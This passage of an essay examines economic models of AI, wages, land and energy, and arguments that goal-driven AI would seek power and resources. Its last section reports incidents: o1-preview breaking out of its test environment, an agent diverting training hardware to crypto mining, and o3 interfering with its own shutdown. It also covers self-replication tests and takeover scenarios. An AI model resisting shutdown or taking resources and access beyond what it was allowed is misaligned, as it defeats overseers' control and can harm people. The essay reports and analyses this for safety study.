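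Land is a more permanent limit, though a distant one. If solar farms covered half of the world's farmland and produced as much per hectare as typical American ones, they would supply about 260 TW, or 13 times the world's present energy use. Data centres' electricity use would reach that amount in about 60 years if it kept growing by 15% a year from its 2025 level.

### Machines that replace workers

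Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built one of the earliest formal models of AI and wages. Output depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*), ordinary computers (*M*) and all other capital (*K*):

output = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can do the same work. In a competitive market, a worker earns the extra output that one more worker adds.

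At first, intelligent machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds them. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the return on one more only just justifies its cost. People doing the same work can't earn more than the machines, so:

wage = computer price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall)

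If both rates are constant, wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Hanson's example, those prices halve every two years, which would cut a $100 daily wage to $12.50 in six years, even as the economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%.

This result assumes that companies can keep building machine workers at an ever lower cost. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give a reason to doubt this, which is that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have improved faster, and software can lower the cost of a machine worker even when hardware doesn't get cheaper. Hanson also finds an exception to the result. Wages keep rising with the economy if people always spend a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide, perhaps for status.

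### Land and energy as fixed resources

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, adds a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. His simplest equation is:

output = *T*^α × (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1−α)

*T* is the fixed resource, *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities. People and machines both need a certain amount of output for upkeep. Their numbers grow when they receive more than that and shrink when they receive less.

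Each extra worker adds less output because more workers share the fixed resource. If a machine does the same work as a person but needs a tenth of the upkeep, the number of machines grows until the pay for that work covers only a machine's upkeep. A person doing the work would then earn a tenth of what they need to live.

As machines become ever more productive, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

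1. People keep all the property, so machines receive only their upkeep.
2. AI has no use for the fixed resources that people's goods require.
3. AI needs something that only human labour can help to produce.

AI without bodies comes closest to meeting the second condition, but it still needs energy.

The results depend mainly on the assumption that the supply of the shared resource is fixed and that AI can own part of it. A fixed supply describes land better than it describes electricity.

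Barnett's model includes capital that people can build, such as factories and roads, as well as land:

output = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here *L* counts both human and AI workers, and *W* is land or another fixed resource. If labour and capital both become *n* times as large, the wage is multiplied by *n*^(−c). When landowners receive 10% of income (c = 0.1), a thousandfold increase in workers and capital halves the wage. Technology would have to double output to offset that fall. For wages to fall 95%, workers and capital would have to increase 10-trillion-fold.

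Wages fall much sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they need. If a is 0.6 and capital stays the same, increasing the number of workers about 1,800-fold cuts wages by 95%. Barnett thinks this could happen because software can spread as fast as manufacturers make chips, while doubling a railway network takes far longer. But he also thinks AI could speed up construction and research enough to keep wages rising for many years.

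Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because he assumes that technology must eventually stop improving. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding workers to the same land must lower wages. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

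The model doesn't produce these odds, and its equation may understate the danger from scarce energy. In the equation, other inputs can replace the fixed one easily enough that its owners' share stays at 10% however scarce it becomes. If nothing could replace energy, its owners' share would rise and wages would fall sooner.

### Compute as the scarce resource

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a result that is better for people. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, that each kind takes a certain amount of compute, and that total compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. AI eventually does all bottleneck work, although people may work alongside it. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay entirely with people.

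A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute she saves. If replacing her for a day would take five units of compute, and each unit could add $20 of output elsewhere, she earns $100 a day. People in jobs that companies choose not to automate earn less than it would cost to replace them, since companies would otherwise automate those jobs.

Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AI level. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, they would work elsewhere only if their work added at least as much value there, so their pay must be at least as high. Labour's share of all income still shrinks towards zero, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

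In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute becomes constant, so wages eventually stop rising. If Restrepo assumes that AI can also do science, technology keeps improving and wages keep rising. Smith's hope of ever higher pay therefore depends on continued technical progress, which Barnett expects to end.

Restrepo assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are also scarce, because the zone without AI would then have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

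But compute needs energy. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world could eventually do 10⁵⁴ operations per second. That would take the output of trillions of Suns, even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for today's type of chip. Matching every human brain would take only about 28 GW at that limit, if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right. Efficient hardware therefore makes Restrepo's assumption more realistic, at least until growth in compute offsets the efficiency gains.

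Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Materials such as rare earths could limit growth. Restrepo also compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's workers already benefit from machines that make them more productive. They could therefore lose from the remaining steps toward full automation even if his result is correct.

### Horses

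Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed. Smith explains that the scarce resources were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals, and that feed was not the main problem because food became cheaper.

In a hypothetical example, a horse hauls $10 worth of goods a day, and its stable, feed and care cost $8, so it is worth keeping. If the same space and staff could earn $15 a day with lorries, the owner would earn more by replacing the horse, even though it works as well as before. AI could affect workers in the same way by raising the price of the land and energy they need.

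Unlike horses, people whose labour loses its value can still live on rent, dividends or a state pension. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided how many to breed. Many people own homes, land or a share of a pension fund, and people also own the AI and can vote for governments that tax it.

People with no property and little political influence are in a weaker position. Smith gives two examples of markets sending a local resource to richer people far away. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

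### Who owns the land, energy and shares

When the price of energy rises, people who use more energy than they own lose money to people who own more than they use. This table shows what two workers have left after paying for energy. Each earns $100 a day and uses 50 kWh. One owns no energy source, and the other's share of a power station produces 60 kWh a day.

| Price per kWh | Owns only labour | Also owns 60 kWh a day |
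|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $95 | $101 |
| $1.00 | $50 | $110 |
| $2.00 | $0 | $120 |

American electricity customers and power-plant owners are already on opposite sides of this divide in PJM's capacity auctions.

In these models, how people fare also depends on what they own. In Hanson's model, people's incomes can rise quickly while wages collapse, if people keep a constant fraction of all capital. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) similarly expect most people to become much better off, because wages are only one source of income. They published the essay through their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Restrepo adds that even if scarce land pushed wages down, the total of wages and land rents would still rise.

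These claims are about totals, and a tenant with no savings receives none of the land rent, however large it is. The total helps people only while people own the resource. In Korinek's model, machines that own part of the fixed resource use its income to multiply, and fewer people can live on the rest. Smith also worries that AI might one day demand to own itself. AI could gain that ownership through the law as well as by force.

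### Taxes, transfers and reserved energy

Technology that raises total output makes it possible to compensate everyone who loses from it, but doesn't guarantee that they will be compensated. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) argue that governments could plausibly fund the compensation with taxes that don't discourage production. A tax on land values is the usual example, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. A tax on new power stations would be riskier, since it could discourage investment that lowers energy prices.

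The working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* argues that if redistribution through taxes and transfers wastes enough output, workers may end up worse off whatever the government does, in which case it is rational for them to resist the technology.

Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income from the profits of compute, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. When Smith reposted his essay, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the energy and land that data centres use. Such a limit would keep energy available for people. It would also keep AI scarce, which in his argument protects wages, but society would lose whatever the additional AI could have produced.

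A fixed cash payment protects people poorly against an energy shortage. Five dollars a day buys 50 kWh at $0.10 per kWh but only 2.5 kWh at $2. A government could link the payment to the energy price, or give each person a right to a fixed quantity of energy. If people could sell what they didn't use, those who own only their labour would also own energy. Someone with a right to 50 kWh who used 40 would earn $20 a day at the $2 price. Reserving 50 kWh a day for everyone would take about five sixths of the world's current energy use, so most of the energy for AI's growth would have to come from new supply.

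Smith expects most governments to step in before AI deprives people of the energy they need to live. Korinek and Stiglitz are less sure, because rich innovators could use their political influence to resist redistribution. During the Industrial Revolution, innovators had a reason to support public schooling because they needed educated workers. Owners of sufficiently capable machines would not need such workers. Workers are therefore likely to have more bargaining power over taxes and property rights before AI can replace them than afterwards.

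## Arguments about what AI systems with their own goals would take

An AI system with its own goals, and enough power to ignore taxes and property rights, could take energy and materials instead of buying them. The usual argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. Capable AI agents will pursue goals.
2. Energy and matter help with almost any goal.
3. Some goals can never be fully satisfied, so an agent with such a goal always has a use for more.
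4. An agent strong enough to take resources doesn't need to trade for them.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an influential early version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he says that advanced AI systems will have several "drives", or tendencies, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people.

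Omohundro expects capable systems to have consistent goals because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, using up time and energy. Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would remove such flaws from itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

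Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not share human values. But many goals would give it the same reasons to seek resources, which it could use to run more computers, make backups or build defences. He rejects the idea that an AI would stop once it had enough computing power for its own mind and a virtual world. Even an AI that cared only about one planet could use resources from elsewhere to plan for that planet and protect it.

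A limited goal might not limit the resources an agent takes. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as it sacrificed nothing it cared about. But the benefit of checking shrinks quickly. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check cuts it tenfold, the tenth check adds only about a hundred-billionth of the goal's value. A very small drawback to checking, or a very slight concern for people, would be enough to stop the AI. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has no similar point at which the benefit of using more resources becomes negligible.

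Bostrom also allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for collecting resources, or whose equally powerful rivals already hold those resources.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of this argument into mathematics. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by taking actions, and each state gives it a reward. The agent acts optimally, so it always gets the most reward it can over time. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as:

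power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much future rewards count. The average covers many possible reward functions, so power means the ability to achieve many different goals.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can choose among *n* such states has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1).

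The theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states, A, B and C. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping its rewards for shutdown and A gives a reward function under which the agent does best by staying on. Reward functions that favour staying on must therefore be at least as common as those that favour shutdown. The same swap can be made with B and C, which strengthens the result. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, in a small example environment, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the possible arrangements of any set of rewards.

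The result holds only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. An agent that considers only its next reward gains nothing from having more options later.

Power in this sense means having options, not energy. An agent that expects people to switch it off for stealing electricity could keep more options by not stealing. The gain from each extra option can also become tiny. In the *n*/(*n* + 1) example, going from one option to two adds 0.17 to the agent's power, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.0001.

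*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that such theorems make specific assumptions about the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. But it concludes that there is some truth in the idea that many goals make power useful, and that this idea is likely to predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of getting nearly absolute power.

The gap between an optimal agent and a trained one is a more serious problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Turner's own warning that trained systems don't optimise reward. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the resulting model need not seek reward. Companies also don't pick goals at random, so counting possible reward functions can't give the probability that a particular product will seek power.

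Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: power would help agents achieve their goals, agents will pursue it, and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. He thinks the leading arguments don't establish the third claim.

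That is a good objection to confident predictions of catastrophe, but competition for energy requires much weaker assumptions. An AI that used someone else's servers or electricity without permission would be competing with the owner, even if it had no interest in ruling anyone.

### Why a powerful AI might limit itself

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, models a "jungle economy" in which the strongest agent takes everything if it always wants more. In the basic version, the AI starts with no resources, agents lose nothing by using their strength, and weak agents can't join forces.

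Gans then makes the AI pay to become strong. It chooses a strength *y* that gives it the most resources after this cost:

net gain = resources of everyone weaker than *y* − cost of reaching *y*

For example, suppose 100 people each hold one unit, and an AI must use *n*²/200 units to become strong enough to rob the weakest *n* of them. Robbing each additional person gains the AI more than it uses, so it robs all 100 and uses 50 units on strength. If the amount needed doubles to *n*²/100, robbing the 51st person would use slightly more than the one unit that person holds, so the AI stops at 50 people and the others keep what they have. Better defences can therefore protect some people even from an AI that always wants more.

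Gans's most surprising result depends on his assumption that an AI can become stronger only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its creator and have a different goal, so it would keep the resources for itself. An AI that wants paperclips would end up with none if it switched the specialist on, so it never would. It could still create research assistants, because they would not become strong enough to take its resources. It would have to get those resources through voluntary trade, which he says can't make people worse off.

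The result fails if an AI can make itself stronger without changing its goal, and Gans says he can't settle whether this is possible. An AI's restraint also wouldn't stop a company from building a stronger AI. Voluntary trade can hurt people who take no part in it, as when a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity prices.

### Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth alone

Some people expect a superintelligence to ignore Earth because space has so much more energy and matter. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and the Sun contains nearly all the matter in the solar system. *On eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the best nearby source of mass and energy for making computers.

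In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that abundant resources elsewhere would not be enough to protect Earth. Their model divides the universe into regions. If an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, can get more resources out of it than it puts in, and can use the surplus elsewhere, its best plan always includes taking resources from that region. This holds even if the agent has access to asteroids. An agent indifferent to Earth would leave it alone only if collecting Earth's resources used at least as much as it gained.

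They think an agent is unlikely to leave Earth's resources alone, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. The living matter on all the world's land would supply very roughly 20 years of present energy use. An agent with too few machines might still start with richer places, which would delay its use of Earth but not rule it out.

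In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do so. Leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would reduce the energy collected by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

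Earth is also the nearest source of resources for any AI that people build. Satellites could hold only about 9 GW of computing in the launch scenario described earlier, so an AI would probably depend on Earth's power stations and mines for years before it could use much of the Sun's output. During that time, the resources people need would be a large share of those the AI could reach. If the AI later took the Sun apart, people would lose their sunlight even if the AI never touched Earth.

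#### Reasons it might spare people

A commenter on the LessWrong essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agrees that superintelligences that don't care about people won't spare the sunlight, but says they might care slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even a very small amount of concern could be enough to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of the superintelligences' resources.

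In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, an agent leaves a region alone if it values doing so more than whatever it could achieve with the region's resources. If the value of sunlight is proportional to its amount, an agent that valued an undisturbed Earth a billionth as much as everything else would leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. For an AI economy growing 15% a year, giving up that sunlight would be equivalent to a delay of about a tenth of a second.

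An AI that cared slightly about people might still not preserve the lives they want. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 800 GW in total, a small fraction of the sunlight reaching Earth. An agent that wanted only to keep people alive could supply their food and take most of the land. He also thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence care about people, so it is little reassurance that sparing them would take few resources.

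Trade could protect people if they produced something the AI couldn't get more efficiently by taking their resources and using them itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that trade lasts only while it gains the AI more than force would. Law might last longer if several AI systems of similar strength relied on it to protect their property from one another. These systems might respect people's property too, because an exception for people could weaken everyone's rights. But they could also agree on rules that protected only their own property.

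Law can help AI systems displace people. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, do most of the work and become most of the voters. Covering farmland with solar panels for machines then pays better than growing food, and most people starve without anyone intending it. The scenario is fictional, with invented dates, and it requires governments to give up a great deal of control. But no one has to seize resources or act with hostility until people protest.

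Conflict would also harm an AI's own interests, especially while it still depended on people to maintain power stations and make chips. An attack could destroy the equipment it wanted. This reason to avoid conflict weakens once machines can maintain themselves. But Bostrom notes that an AI might see people as a threat as well as a source of materials, which could give it a reason to attack even if their resources were worth little.

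### How efficiency changes what an agent would take

If an agent's goal can be satisfied, more efficient hardware lowers the energy the agent needs. Suppose a goal requires a fixed amount of computation that takes 100 GW. Chips 200 times as efficient, near the estimated limit for today's technology, would cut that to 0.5 GW, which a single large solar farm with batteries could supply.

For an agent that always wants more computation, better chips make every joule more valuable:

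computation gained = efficiency × energy taken

Suppose such an agent values leaving people's energy alone at 100 points and each unit of computation at one point. If the energy would provide 10 units of computation, the agent leaves it alone. With chips 200 times as efficient, the same energy would provide 2,000 units, so the agent takes it. An agent's slight concern for people could therefore stop protecting them as hardware becomes more efficient.

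More efficient hardware doesn't make every attack worthwhile, because an attack that uses two joules to capture one still loses energy. And if each doubling of computation is worth the same to the agent, 1% more energy adds the same value however efficient the chips are.

The agent might develop efficient hardware itself. In another paper, Omohundro (2007) lists a drive for efficiency alongside the drive for resources. He expects the efficiency drive to lead to reversible computing and to replacing physical things with virtual ones. An AI with no body and extremely efficient chips could therefore still seek all the energy it can get.

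### What current models have done

Some AI models have used computing resources in ways nobody asked for. In a 2024 security test that Yudkowsky cites, the program that OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into failed to start because of a fault. The model found an unintended way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and got the answer from it. Yudkowsky thinks training models to solve harder problems also trains them to be this persistent.

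A more direct example came from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the end of 2025, they reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had diverted some of its training hardware to mining cryptocurrency, although no instruction had mentioned mining. This resembles the behaviour Omohundro predicted, since computing power and money help with many goals. But the researchers did not show that ROME had a lasting goal that the money would serve.

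Other tests measure whether models could acquire resources if someone told them to. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would need to complete to copy itself and keep running. The best models at the time could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks, and later models are more capable. The tests did not measure whether models would choose to do these things without being asked.

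Instructions can make an AI system much less likely to resist being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a program meant to switch it off. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. This fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something designers can counteract, although a 7% rate of interference would be far too high for a system in charge of a power grid.

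Thorstad offers evidence on the other side. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer shows that a model can understand the limits people leave unstated, which makes crude misreadings of a goal less likely. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still break a rule during a long task if that would help it succeed.

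The incidents with o1-preview and ROME support the premise that capable agents will sometimes use helpful resources without permission. They give much less support to the premise that agents will have goals that can never be satisfied. o1-preview, for example, used its extra access for a task with a clear end. According to *The Veto Variable*, researchers still don't know whether the most advanced trained models internally treat being shut down as a loss. A better way to test for unlimited goals would be to give an agent more computing power than its task could use and see whether it kept trying to get more.
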